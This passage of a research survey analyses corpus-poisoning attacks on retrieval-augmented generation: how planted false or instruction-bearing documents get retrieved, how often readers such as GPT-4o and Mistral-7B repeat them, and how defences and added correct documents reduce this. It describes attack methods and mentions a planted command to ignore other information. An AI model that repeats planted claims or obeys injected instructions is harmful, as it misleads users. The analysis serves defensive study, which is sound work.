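A model can answer many test questions without retrieving anything, so a planted claim also has to overcome what the model learned in training. The experiment with 118 questions gives some idea of how hard that is. With equal numbers of correct and altered documents, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4 41 per cent and GPT-4o 18 per cent. However, signs of authority raised GPT-4o's error rate to 56 per cent, so its prior knowledge protected it only partly.

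Zhurekbay and colleagues compared eight readers, including some released in 2026, using the same retriever and one planted document per question. The table shows how often replies from five of these readers contained the planted answer, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

| Reader | Plain claim | Authority (AuthChain) | Update (CorruptRAG) | Denial (DenialRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
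| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

Within each column, the retrieval method and the type of planted document are the same, so the differences come mainly from the readers. The denial succeeded 90 per cent of the time with Mistral-7B and 40 per cent with GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.2 repeated the planted answer more often than the older GPT-4o for all four kinds of document, so newer models are not always more resistant.

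The claim that the answer had changed was still 79 per cent effective against GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can check a claim about a settled fact against what it learned in training, but cannot so easily rule out a later change. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Their scoring may also exaggerate the effect, because any reply that contains the planted answer counts as a success. In an example from *PoisonedRAG*, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", and that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. Automatic matching counted this as a success for the attack. A newer model that reported both answers and preferred the correct one would be scored the same way.

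Success rates also vary widely between laboratories. CorruptRAG averaged 46 per cent against GPT-4o in this comparison, but the same version averaged 87 per cent in the work that introduced it. AuthChain averaged 52 per cent here and 84 per cent originally. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which may explain part of the gap. It is therefore more reliable to compare results within one experiment than between experiments.

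The best evidence that the reading model matters comes from methods that change how it reads without changing which documents the retriever returns. InstructRAG, as tested here, adds instructions to treat retrieved text sceptically. AstuteRAG has the model compare the passages with its own knowledge before it answers. With GPT-5.2, InstructRAG reduced the average success rate of the CorruptRAG document from 84 per cent to 24 per cent, and AstuteRAG reduced it to 6 per cent.

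Some models benefited less. AstuteRAG reduced the rate from 77 to 51 per cent for Mistral-7B, but only from 52 to 49 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-flash. InstructRAG, however, reduced DeepSeek's rate to 14 per cent.

Relying on prior knowledge also has a drawback, because operators often use retrieval to supply information that the model lacks or learned in an outdated form. Suppose the health service changes its advice on back pain and publishes a leaflet explaining that the old advice no longer applies. That leaflet resembles a CorruptRAG text in form, and a reading model that always preferred what it learned in training would reject both. For private information, such as a clinic's opening hours, the model has no prior knowledge to check against. Most of the experiments use public questions with short factual answers, for which prior knowledge is likely to be unusually helpful.

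The evidence on recent models has other gaps. None of the eight readers is from Anthropic or Google, and models stronger than all eight were available by December 2026. The tests of InstructRAG and AstuteRAG did not include GPT-5.5, and the tests of position used only the two small models.

*ConflictScore* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B contradictory passages on 100 questions and asked for short reports. The models often took one side. Explicitly asking for balance lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's score for one-sidedness only from 0.513 to 0.502.

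*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting statements in a text of about 1,000 words and asked models to answer with only a name. The models almost always gave one name without mentioning the other. The instruction discouraged explanation, but the models still failed to mention most conflicts without it. A user may therefore get a confident answer with no sign that the retrieved documents disagreed.

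### What a reader cannot restore

Someone who holds the ranking view can reply that even a careful reader cannot restore a document that others have displaced. If a planted text has no effect unless the retriever returns it, its success rate is a product:

success rate = share of questions for which it is retrieved × success rate once retrieved

For the plain text and GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the product is 0.99 × 0.53 = 0.52. For CorruptRAG it is 0.98 × 0.91 = 0.89. The first factor is close to one in most of these tests because the planted texts match their questions closely. The tests are therefore useful for comparing how models read, but they can't show that ranking is unimportant, since ranking varies little in them.

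When retrieval is less reliable, it can become the main limit on an attack's success. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on MS MARCO, with a corpus of about 9,100 ordinary passages, a ToxicRAG document reached the context for 66 per cent of questions, and the attack succeeded for 61 to 63 per cent, depending on the reading model. A more persuasive document could have raised the success rate by only a few points, far less than one that was retrieved every time could have.

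The single-document tests also fill most of the context with other passages, and several of the reader's safeguards depend on those passages. Counting helps only if some passages give the correct answer. The defence that cut the plain text's success to 14 per cent worked by supplying such passages. RobustRAG's vote has the same weakness, because if all five passages support the false answer, every group will probably return it.

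A sceptical model might reject all five, but it would then have to abstain or answer from its training, much as it would if the context held only copies of the question.

In the health library, a strong model that received five chunks recommending magnets might express doubt about them and even mention that trials had found no benefit. But it could not cite the library's own trial reports or note that 400 other chunks in the corpus contradicted these five. Whether any of those 400 reach the context depends on how well the best of them match the question.

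## The view that the surrounding corpus decides

In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, five planted texts took nearly every place in the context, even though the corpus held millions of passages. People who stress the surrounding corpus reply that almost none of those millions were real competitors. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examined the top five passages for Natural Questions items with nothing planted. For most items, only one of the five supported the correct answer. An encyclopedia tends to state a fact in one or two places, so even 2.7 million Wikipedia passages may contain very little about when a particular phone came out. On this view, a few documents outweigh a large corpus only where it has little material close to the query.

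### Size and local density

The *local density* of a corpus around a query is the number of its documents that score high enough to compete for a place in the context. It can be lower in a huge corpus than in a small one.

With the invented scores used earlier for the health library, we would expect about 2.5 of its 400 chunks on magnets and back pain to score above 0.75, compared with an expected 0.01 documents from a million unrelated ones. Doubling the number of unrelated documents would add another 0.01 competitors above that score, while doubling the number of relevant chunks would add 2.5.

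A larger corpus usually contains more documents that match a given query. An experiment that varies corpus size without controlling the number of matching documents therefore can't show which of the two matters.

Very small collections often have few documents close to any given query. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a system that looks up policy rules before it responds. One planted rule in a base of about 60 reached the context for roughly 85 per cent of the prompts tested.

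Counting the documents on a topic can also overstate local density, because trained retrievers favour some kinds of document whatever the query. They learn from documents that human annotators have marked as relevant, and annotators judge only part of a collection. According to *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, annotators tend to mark self-contained summaries of mainstream topics and often leave niche, fragmentary or highly technical documents unjudged.

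To test whether training can create such a preference, the researchers put a meaningless marker on 90 per cent of the relevant training documents and 10 per cent of the others. Retrievers trained on these documents were worse at finding relevant documents that lacked the marker. BM25, which doesn't learn from examples, showed no such effect. Three leading retrievers also had similar preferences, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.69 between them.

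A chunk of statistics from a magnet trial may therefore rank below a general article on back pain, even if it answers the question better. If many of the library's 400 chunks are like this, they offer less competition than you would expect from their number.

### Adding correct documents near the question

The most direct evidence for this view comes from RAG Security Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that changes local density while leaving the corpus almost the same size. They attacked 100 questions from each of five public question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and a retrieval depth of five. They then repeated the attacks after adding 5 or 30 correct texts per question, which enlarged the Natural Questions corpus by only 0.02 or 0.11 per cent.

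The table shows results for four attacks, averaged over the five question sets. CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date, has two versions. One fills in a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the text as ordinary prose.

| Attack | Measure | Original corpus | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Context share | 96% | 50% | 20% |
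| | Success rate | 76% | 23% | 6% |
| Planted instruction to give the wrong answer | Context share | 92% | 19% | 6% |
| | Success rate | 95% | 21% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG, template | Context share | 86% | 6% | 1% |
| | Success rate | 90% | 11% | 1% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | Context share | 97% | 50% | 26% |
| | Success rate | 94% | 55% | 25% |

Three further attacks that aimed at a particular wrong answer had average success rates of 71 to 97 per cent on the original corpora and 3 to 10 per cent after the larger addition. The extra texts also raised accuracy on the Natural Questions items when there was no attack, from 82 to 98 per cent.

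A simple calculation accounts for much of the change in context share. If m planted texts and c correct ones match the question equally well, and both outscore everything else, they should divide the places in proportion to their numbers:

expected context share of planted texts = m / (m + c)

In proportion to their numbers, five planted texts would hold a 50 per cent share against five correct texts and 14 per cent against 30. The PoisonedRAG texts held 50 and 20 per cent. The millions of other passages in each corpus made little difference.

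The correct texts competed this evenly partly because of how the researchers prepared them. GPT-4o-mini generated the texts, and the researchers put the target question at the start of each, which is also how PoisonedRAG texts get retrieved. An operator could do this only for questions they expected. Ordinary leaflets and articles that answer a question in their own words would probably give less protection, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much less.

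A few closer matches can quickly raise the entry score. Texts from the template version of CorruptRAG outscored most passages in the original corpora, but they held only 6 per cent of the places in the retrieved results after the researchers added five closer matches per question.

Local density does not explain everything, however, because the content of the planted texts also affected the answer. Adding correct documents reduced what the attacker could get into the context. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG and the rewritten CorruptRAG text each held half the context, but PoisonedRAG succeeded 23 per cent of the time and the rewritten text 55 per cent. After the larger addition, the rewritten text still succeeded 44 per cent of the time on MS MARCO.

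### Crowding without an attacker

Nearby documents can also push one another out of the retrieved results even when none were planted. Ashrafi and Roth (*The Crowded Embedding Space*, 2026) model a query with one correct document, on a minority topic, in a corpus with many documents on a similar but more popular topic.

Let N be the number of documents on the majority topic, and let I be the chance that a random one of them lies closer to the query than the correct document does. If the majority documents fall independently, the number that outrank the correct one follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of Λ = N × I. The retriever returns the correct document only if fewer than k others are closer:

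chance of retrieval = sum over j from 0 to k − 1 of e^(−Λ) × Λ^j / j!

The critical point is N = k/I, at which k majority documents lie closer on average. This is the same calculation as Meivar and Avidan's k/x, but it includes only documents on the neighbouring topic.

Suppose the health library has a single chunk on magnets, and one in 1,000 of its general chunks on back pain lies closer to the question than the magnet chunk does. With k at 5, the critical number is 5,000. Although the magnet chunk's content and position stay the same, its chance of retrieval is 89 per cent when there are 2,500 general chunks, 44 per cent when there are 5,000 and 3 per cent when there are 10,000.

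Ashrafi and Roth looked for the same effect in real material. They kept a small group of documents fixed, added documents on similar topics, and measured how often the top result was still correct:

- For 50 film noir plots, the rate fell below 20 per cent after they had added about 2,000 plots of crime, action and thriller films.
- For 100 newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, it fell to roughly 20 per cent with 15,000 posts on other subjects.
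- For 100 pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora, it began to fall steeply at about 25,000 unrelated questions and was below 60 per cent at about 200,000.

The Quora decline is spread over an eightfold increase in competitors, so it is hardly the sudden change that their term "phase transition" implies. The film test also defines correctness loosely, counting a result as right only if it is labeled film noir, even though a crime film may have the more similar plot.

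Restricting each query to one correct document matters more for retrieval competition. Ashrafi and Roth argue that extra correct documents would only slightly delay the collapse, because the closest one determines the outcome. Under their formula, however, the effect could be much larger if an added document is a closer match. The volume around a query grows with distance raised to the power of the number of dimensions. If the embeddings effectively use ten dimensions and the surrounding documents are evenly spread, a correct document that is 10 per cent closer to the query has 65 per cent fewer competitors closer than it is. The critical number of majority documents then nearly triples. The same reasoning explains how a query-matched document can still be retrieved from a crowded region where ordinary ones can't.

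A topic can also become harder to find without any change to the corpus. Ashrafi and Roth simulated a system that keeps adjusting its embeddings in response to users, 98 per cent of whom ask about the majority topic. Retrieval of film noir plots stayed above 80 per cent for about 1,500 steps and then fell below 10 per cent within another 500. They chose the settings to make learning strong relative to random noise, so the simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

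### Near misses in financial reports

Company reports are a more practical case because many of their passages differ only in year or business segment. A search for one segment's 2023 revenue may return its 2022 revenue, or another segment's 2023 revenue. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such contradictory passages displace the right one more than other passages of similar difficulty do.

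For each of 400 questions, a reranker ordered the supporting passage and 30 distractors, once with distractors that contradicted a detail of the question and once with compatible ones. The two sets of distractors had almost the same average similarity to the question (0.612 and 0.611) and matched in length, company and other features. The supporting passage reached the top ten for 88.3 per cent of questions with compatible distractors and 73.6 per cent with contradictory ones. It ranked 3.34 places lower on average with the contradictory distractors.

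A reranker that scores each passage separately can demote the supporting passage only by scoring more of the other passages above it. This can happen even when two sets of passages have equal averages, since one set may have more scores at the top. The experiment shows that contradictory passages take more places than their average similarity would suggest, but it doesn't show which of their features raises their scores.

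Zhou and colleagues also increased the number of distractors from 10 to 60, and the supporting passage reached the top ten less often. The rate fell from 97.7 to 71.2 per cent with distractors that contradicted the question, and from 88.8 to 49.0 per cent with distractors chosen for sharing the question's words.

The researchers measured how often this happens in ordinary retrieval by searching an index with no distractors added for particular questions. Of 571 questions, 184 had a supporting passage ranked between 11th and 100th. For each of these, the researchers deleted every higher-ranked passage that contradicted the question, without rescoring the rest. They counted the failure as crowding if a supporting passage then moved into the top ten, which happened for 80 of the 184 questions, or 43.5 per cent.

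Another 147 questions had no supporting passage in the top 100, so crowding of this kind explains about a quarter of all top-ten failures. The deletion test helps identify which documents occupy the top ten. It can't show why they ranked so high, because deleting any other passages ranked above the supporting one would also move it up.

### Why studies of corpus growth disagree

If nearby competitors matter more than total size, the effect of enlarging a corpus should depend on what the new documents are. Several experiments allow a rough test:

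- Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, divided 264 million web pages into 12 roughly random parts and made them searchable one part at a time.
- Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, kept the 16 documents that answered 32 questions about Wyoming's transport department and added others from the same department.
- *FormBench* (2026) enlarged a collection of passages from patents on chemical formulations.
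- Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, added general web pages to a corpus that they had collected for 830 difficult research questions.

| Study | Documents added | Growth | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | More web pages, including new answers | 22 million to 264 million | Correct answers, largest model, Natural Questions | 32.5% | 37.7% |
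| Subedi and colleagues | Others from the same department | 54 to 1,128 | Answer documents found in top 10 | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| *FormBench* | Other patent passages | 23,000 to 749,000 | nDCG@10, an OpenAI embedding model | 0.497 | 0.235 |
| Chen and colleagues | General web pages | 100,000 to 9.8 million | Evidence found in top 5, embeddings | 14.5% | 11.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | General web pages | 100,000 to 9.8 million | Evidence found in top 5, BM25 | 1.2% | 2.2% |

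The amount a corpus grows does not predict how much retrieval worsens. A 33-fold increase in patent passages cut the ranking score by more than half, while a 98-fold increase in general web pages reduced what the embedding retriever found by a fifth. These results use different measures and different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that documents on the same subject harm retrieval more than unrelated ones.

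Ning and colleagues got better answers as the corpus grew because each new part of the web could contain passages that answered the questions. The eight chunks given to the model became more likely to include the correct answer, but the model's success at using those answers stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from the first few additions, and later gains were hard to distinguish from noise.

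In the Wyoming experiment, the correct answers stayed the same while competing documents were added. The proportion of the top ten chunks that came from the right documents fell from 76 to 28 per cent. That drop may overstate the damage, because every chunk from another document was counted as wrong, even if it was useful. Restricting the search to the right category of document brought more relevant chunks into the context but did not significantly improve the generated answers.

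Having more text on a subject can also reduce the share of chunks retrieved from other categories, as it did in the department's library. When users asked about the design manual, which had 1,405 chunks, 53 per cent of the retrieved chunks came from other categories. For the construction manual, which had 6,641 chunks, the figure was 10 per cent. Subedi and colleagues found the same general tendency across seven state transport departments, with exceptions.

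The opposite movements in *BrowseComp-Plus* have a different cause. With embeddings, adding web pages cannot change the order of the original documents relative to each other. New pages can only push them down the ranking, and the researchers counted every new page as irrelevant because nobody had judged it, so some loss in retrieval scores was almost inevitable. But answer accuracy also fell, from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent, when the model Qwen3-32B used the embedding retriever, so the new pages did not make up for the evidence they displaced.

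Adding pages can change the order in which BM25 ranks the original documents, because it changes BM25's word weights. Chen and colleagues had built the original corpus largely from web searches for parts of the questions, so distinctive words from the questions were probably unusually common in it. Suppose a name appears in 1,000 of the original 100,000 documents and in 2,000 of the added pages. Its idf rises from 4.6 to 8.1, and documents that contain it move up relative to those that match only common words. The researchers attribute the improvement to better word weights, though BM25 still found far less evidence than the embedding retrievers.

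Later experiments with the same questions suggest that even unrelated pages can do some harm. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), accuracy rose from 77 to 81 per cent when a BM25-based search agent using GPT-5.4-mini had ten times as many documents to search. But *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports that it fell from 77 to 69 per cent for the same kind of agent after a tenfold increase, and attributes the fall to the length of the added articles, which made them more likely to share words with a query by chance. In *Dr-DCI* (2026), a different agent's score fell from 80 to 70 correct answers out of 100 after a hundredfold increase in random web pages.

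### Answers rather than bulk

These results suggest that when a corpus opposes a planted claim, the documents that answer the same question protect against it, and the rest help very little. They don't support a general claim that large corpora are safe or vulnerable. Near misses are a poor substitute for documents that answer the question because they raise the score every document needs to be retrieved, which may keep out a planted document but can also keep out the correct one. *RARE* (2026) draws a similar distinction: retrieval gets worse as documents become more alike, but repeated evidence can give the retriever more ways to find an answer.

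No experiment described here varies size and density independently with planted documents present. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) comes close to isolating size by enlarging a company's document collection from 1,144 to 511,959 documents in 28 steps, while keeping the questions, the evidence and a set of difficult distractors fixed. But it compares search methods rather than attacks, and some of the added company documents may be near misses.

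A cleaner test would use the same questions, planted texts, retriever and reader throughout. It would test each of three corpus sizes, such as 100,000, one million and ten million documents, with 0, 5 and 30 correct documents per question. People who had not seen the exact questions should write those documents, so that they resemble documents in a real library. The researchers would need to check that the filler always scores below the entry score, and to keep BM25's word weights fixed. A parallel set of corpora, with near misses in place of the correct documents, would separate the effect of containing the answer from the effect of being similar to the question.

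If local density determines the outcome, the planted texts' share of the context should fall as correct documents are added and stay the same as filler is added. With exact embedding search, filler is certain to have no effect, because documents below the score needed to enter the context can't be retrieved. A more informative comparison would replace the filler with ordinary documents from the same source and count how many answers and near misses each tenfold increase adds. An operator could then estimate whether expanding a particular library would help or hinder retrieval of its correct documents.

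## How closely a document must match the query

In most attack experiments so far, the people who planted the documents knew the exact question, which ordinary authors rarely know. If crowding out depends on that knowledge, the danger is mostly limited to deliberate attacks on predictable questions. But if ordinary writing on the same topic is enough, crowding out could happen unintentionally in any document collection.

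### Copies of the question

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured retrieval without a reader model. They used 623 queries from two public test collections. SciFact has 300 scientific claims to check against 5,183 research abstracts, and NFCorpus has 323 health queries and 3,633 documents. They tested each query against the original corpus plus one, three or five added documents, each containing the full query followed by an unrelated instruction. Five added documents made up 0.10 per cent of SciFact and 0.14 per cent of NFCorpus.

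Their main measure, which the corpus-growth studies also used, is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results). In its simplest form, a relevant document at rank i scores 1/log₂(i + 1) points, which is 1 point for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score from 0 to 1.

The table shows results for a hybrid retriever that merges BM25 with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that computes embeddings from the words documents share. "Evidence kept" is the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten.

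| Added documents | SciFact nDCG@10 | SciFact evidence kept | NFCorpus nDCG@10 | NFCorpus evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.465 | 66.3% | 0.267 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 64.7% | 0.230 | 60.7% |
| 3 | 0.232 | 59.3% | 0.186 | 57.3% |
| 5 | 0.183 | 54.7% | 0.160 | 55.1% |

*Exposure* is the fraction of queries for which the retriever returns at least one added document, here in the top ten. On SciFact, it was already 100 per cent with one added document. On NFCorpus, it rose only from 89 per cent with one to 91 per cent with five. The extra documents mainly pushed the evidence further down the ranking.

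Across BM25, LSA and the hybrid, five added documents cut nDCG by 40 to 62 per cent. Much of that fall occurs because relevant documents rank lower, even though they are still retrieved. A SciFact query usually has only one relevant abstract. If five new documents push it from first place to sixth, nDCG drops from 1 to 0.36, but a reader that receives ten documents still gets it. With BM25 on SciFact, nDCG fell from 0.662 to 0.255, while the share of queries with evidence in the top ten fell only from 80 to 74 per cent. If only five documents were retrieved, the added ones would probably have taken nearly every place.

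The effect was just as strong with a trained embedding model, BGE-small. When the five added documents contained only the query, exposure was 100 per cent on both collections, and nDCG fell from 0.713 to 0.269 on SciFact and from 0.345 to 0.137 on NFCorpus. Appending the unrelated instruction made almost no difference on SciFact but weakened the effect on NFCorpus, where nDCG fell only to 0.205.

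These documents matched the query word for word. *CamoDocs* (2026) points out that a near-exact match between a user's question and a document is unusual, because people can phrase the same need in many ways. It tested a filter that removes documents closely resembling the query, using a corpus with no planted documents. Accuracy barely changed on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and fell by about three percentage points on MS MARCO. Few useful documents therefore seem to be retrieved because they nearly copy the question. The exceptions on MS MARCO may be web pages that repeat a common question before answering it.

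### Knowing part of the question

An author who cannot predict a whole question may still use some of its words. Sung and colleagues tested this by giving the added documents only two or four words chosen at random from the query. They counted a word as usable if it had at least three letters, appeared in the original corpus and was not a common function word such as "the". The table shows exposure for the hybrid retriever with five added documents. "Long" queries have at least eight usable words.

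| Queries | Average usable words | Words included | Share of usable words | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, 162 long queries | 10.6 | 2 | 19.9% | 39.5% |
| | | 4 | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 2 | 27.8% | 50.7% |
| | | 4 | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 2 | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| | | 4 | 97.4% | 90.1% |

NFCorpus queries are so short that two words cover every usable word in 58 per cent of them, and four words do so in 91 per cent. For most of these queries, the test of partial knowledge was therefore a test of full knowledge, which could make it seem that two words are nearly always enough. The longer SciFact queries provide a fairer test. Knowing a fifth of the usable words led to exposure about two times in five, and knowing two fifths led to exposure nine times in ten.

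Short queries still matter in practice, because any document on the topic may contain most of their words. Someone who writes about magnets and back pain matches the search "magnets back pain" without trying to. But other documents on the topic match it too, so there is more competition. NFCorpus has an average of 38 relevant documents per query and SciFact has 1.1, according to figures in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026).

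The partial-word results probably overstate how easily a document could enter a large collection. The test collection had only a few thousand documents, so any one query may have had few strong competitors. The hybrid retriever also relies partly on shared words, and Sung and colleagues did not repeat this test with BGE-small. Finally, exposure requires only one of the five documents to reach the top ten, which is much easier than filling the context.

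### Text that no one fitted to the question

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They studied whether a retriever would return documents containing hidden instructions meant to take control of a language model. For 100 queries from each of 11 collections, they added one document and checked whether it reached the top five. Text not adapted to the query never did, whatever the collection's size, but text optimised for a particular query did nearly every time on most collections.

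The unadapted text was always the same command to ignore other information and answer "Yes". It was unrelated to the questions, so its failure shows that irrelevant text isn't retrieved, but not that ordinary writing on the topic would also fail.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, included two small tests of text that was at least on topic. In one, they added passages criticising Harry Potter to a collection made from the seven novels and asked 20 questions about how the books portray him. The retriever returned a critical passage among its top three results for one of the 20 questions.

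In the other test, they put ten copies of an advertisement for an invented phone into a collection of 8.8 million web passages. They had also added 200 passages promoting real phones, including some that directly answered the kinds of questions buyers ask. The advertisement never reached the top ten for the buyers' questions they tested. Because the ten copies were identical, the test covered only one text, but it shows that being on the right subject may not be enough.

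Text that answers the specific question does much better, even if it doesn't repeat the question. In *PoisonedRAG*, texts containing only the false claim took 36 to 99 per cent of the places. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write natural-sounding false documents that included the question's terms where they fitted. Across four retrievers and three question sets, these documents took an average of 3.7 to 4.9 of the five places, compared with 4.7 to 5.0 for texts that copied the question. The natural-sounding documents scored 4.8 to 4.9 on a naturalness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.8 to 4.3 for the texts that copied the question.

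Copying the query into a document also doesn't guarantee a high rank if the rest of the document is about something else. When Ben-Tov and Sharif combined a query with an unrelated hateful statement, the passage reached the top ten for 31 to 96 per cent of queries, depending on the retriever. An embedding represents the whole passage, so unrelated text can make it less similar to the query. Chang and colleagues found that on ArguAna, a collection of long arguments, copying the query brought the document into the top five only about 20 per cent of the time.

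The results suggest that a document usually has to address the particular question but need not repeat its wording. A general phone advertisement doesn't tell a reader which phone has the best battery, but a forum post about whether magnets helped someone's back addresses the health library's question even if the poster never saw it. It is still unclear how often such ordinary documents are retrieved, because the writers or programs that produced the successful texts in these experiments had all or part of the question.

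### Influence on one question or many

A document that closely matches one question usually has little effect on other questions. *PoisonedRAG*'s planted texts reached the context for only 0.3 per cent of other questions, and even texts that the researchers had tuned to the retriever reached it for only 0.9 per cent.

Geometry explains much of this. Take n queries whose embeddings all have length one, and let c be the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. The vector with the highest average similarity to all n points in the direction of their mean, and its average similarity to them is

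highest possible average = √((1 + (n − 1) × c) / n)

The limit is 0.90 for 100 closely related queries with c = 0.8, and 0.46 for 100 varied queries with c = 0.2. In the earlier idealised example, the entry score for a million documents was about 0.66. A document near the centre of the related queries could beat that score for most of them, but one near the centre of the varied queries would usually fall short. A single document can therefore cover a narrow topic much more easily than a wide range of subjects.

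Ben-Tov and Sharif measured this trade-off with passages that a program optimised with full access to the retriever. They tested nine retrievers on the same 8.8 million web passages.

| Target | Passages added | Queries with an added passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100%, for all nine retrievers |
| New queries on one topic | 10 | More than 50% on average, for six of the nine |
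| New queries on any subject | 100 | 5% to 20%, for most retrievers |

*TROPT* (2026) likewise found that ten optimised passages, in a collection of about the same size, were retrieved for most new queries about Harry Potter. *FAIRP* (2026) found the same trade-off in an image retrieval system, where images made for one question were more effective overall than images meant to serve a whole category.

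However, some documents do rank highly for many unrelated queries, a pattern researchers call *hubness*. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes how a few items, the hubs, are nearest neighbours to many queries while other items are rarely retrieved. A common cause is that items near the centre of the data are fairly close to everything.

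Hubs can arise without any attack. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 web passages and recorded the top ten for each. With one embedding method, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared, and the other 2,550 filled all 69,800 top-ten places, an average of 27 each. Another method spread the results much more evenly, so hubness depends heavily on the retriever.

An attacker can also try to create a hub. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration for text retrieval in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They optimised short, mostly meaningless passages on one set of questions and tested them on new ones. With the Contriever retriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84 per cent of new Natural Questions items, in a corpus of about 2.7 million passages. With three other retrievers, one passage reached the top 20 for at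 most 1 per cent of questions, and 50 passages did so for 19 to 34 per cent. The passages had no effect on BM25 and almost never worked on retrievers they weren't made for.

Contriever was an unusually easy target. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* repeated the attack on newer models in 2026. Fifty passages reached the top 20 results for 89 to 99.5 per cent of queries with a version of Contriever, 0.3 to 11 per cent with Qwen3 and none with GTE. This is probably because Contriever ranks by dot product rather than cosine similarity, so a passage whose embedding has a very large magnitude can score highly for many queries.

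The newer models may be less safe than these figures suggest, since the test used only one kind of optimisation. Using a stronger method, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a smaller Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable to topic-wide attacks as the average of their nine retrievers. They also found that models tended to be more vulnerable when their embeddings pointed in a narrow range of directions.

Images may be easier to turn into hubs than text, because a program can adjust pixel values in very small steps but can change text only by swapping whole tokens. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) summarises an image-search experiment in which one hub, made using 100 text queries, became the top result for more than 21,000 queries, or 84 per cent of those tested.

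Documents written for one question can also appear in the results for others when the collection is small and all on one subject. Sung and colleagues added the documents for every query to the corpus at once, making up 31 per cent of NFCorpus. With LSA, the top ten results included an average of 7.2 added documents, although only five had been written for the query. LSA represented each document with just 64 numbers in this test, which may have made it harder to separate one health question from another.

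### When the search uses different words

A close match to one wording might be useless if the user phrases the question differently. *PoisonedRAG* tested this with five GPT-4 rewordings of each question, while the planted texts still contained the original wording. The table compares results for the original and reworded questions, with PaLM 2 as the reader. The average lengths are for each full question set.

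| Questions from | Average length | Context share, original | Context share, reworded | Success rate, original | Success rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 6.0 words | 89% | 70% | 91% | 79% |
| Natural Questions | 9.2 words | 96% | 83% | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 17.6 words | 100% | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Planted texts lost more places in the ranking when the questions were shorter. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* found a similar pattern for ordinary documents. Rewording the questions lowered nDCG by 13 to 20 per cent on MS MARCO but by only about 3 per cent on HotpotQA. Changing one word matters more in a six-word question than in a longer one because fewer other words are left to match. Rewording is less useful as a defence because it also weakens the documents that compete with the planted ones.

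On HotpotQA, the success rate fell even though the planted texts still filled the whole context, so the drop must have come from the reader model. *PoisonedRAG* suggests that repeating the user's exact question may make a text more persuasive to the model, which fits this result.

Other attacks also survived rewording fairly well:

- In one test of *Confundo* (2026), the success rate fell from 88 to 81 per cent when the question was reworded.
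- The planted images in *FAIRP* kept an average of 84.4 per cent of their effect.
- *UniC-RAG* (2025) used documents built to serve many queries at once and reports that retrieval and success rates remained high.

A rewording keeps the meaning of the question, so its embedding usually stays close to the original's. Systems that write their own searches can depart much further from what the user typed. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), nearly 80 per cent of users' prompts had more than 20 terms, but almost all the resulting web searches had fewer than 10 to 15. The searches also drew on earlier parts of the conversation, and later searches drew on the results of previous ones. A document that copied the user's prompt would have matched few of these searches exactly.

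Chang and colleagues saw the effect in an email assistant that wrote its own searches. An email that copied the user's question always reached the top five in three of four tasks, but in the fourth it did so only 56 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 63 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. The rest of the email in that task had little in common with the search, which seems to explain the difference.

An agent that searches repeatedly gives each document several chances to be retrieved. If a document had a 40 per cent chance in each of three independent searches, it would have a 78 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Real searches are not independent, so the gain is smaller. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents tend to alternate between substantially rewording a query and repeating an earlier one.

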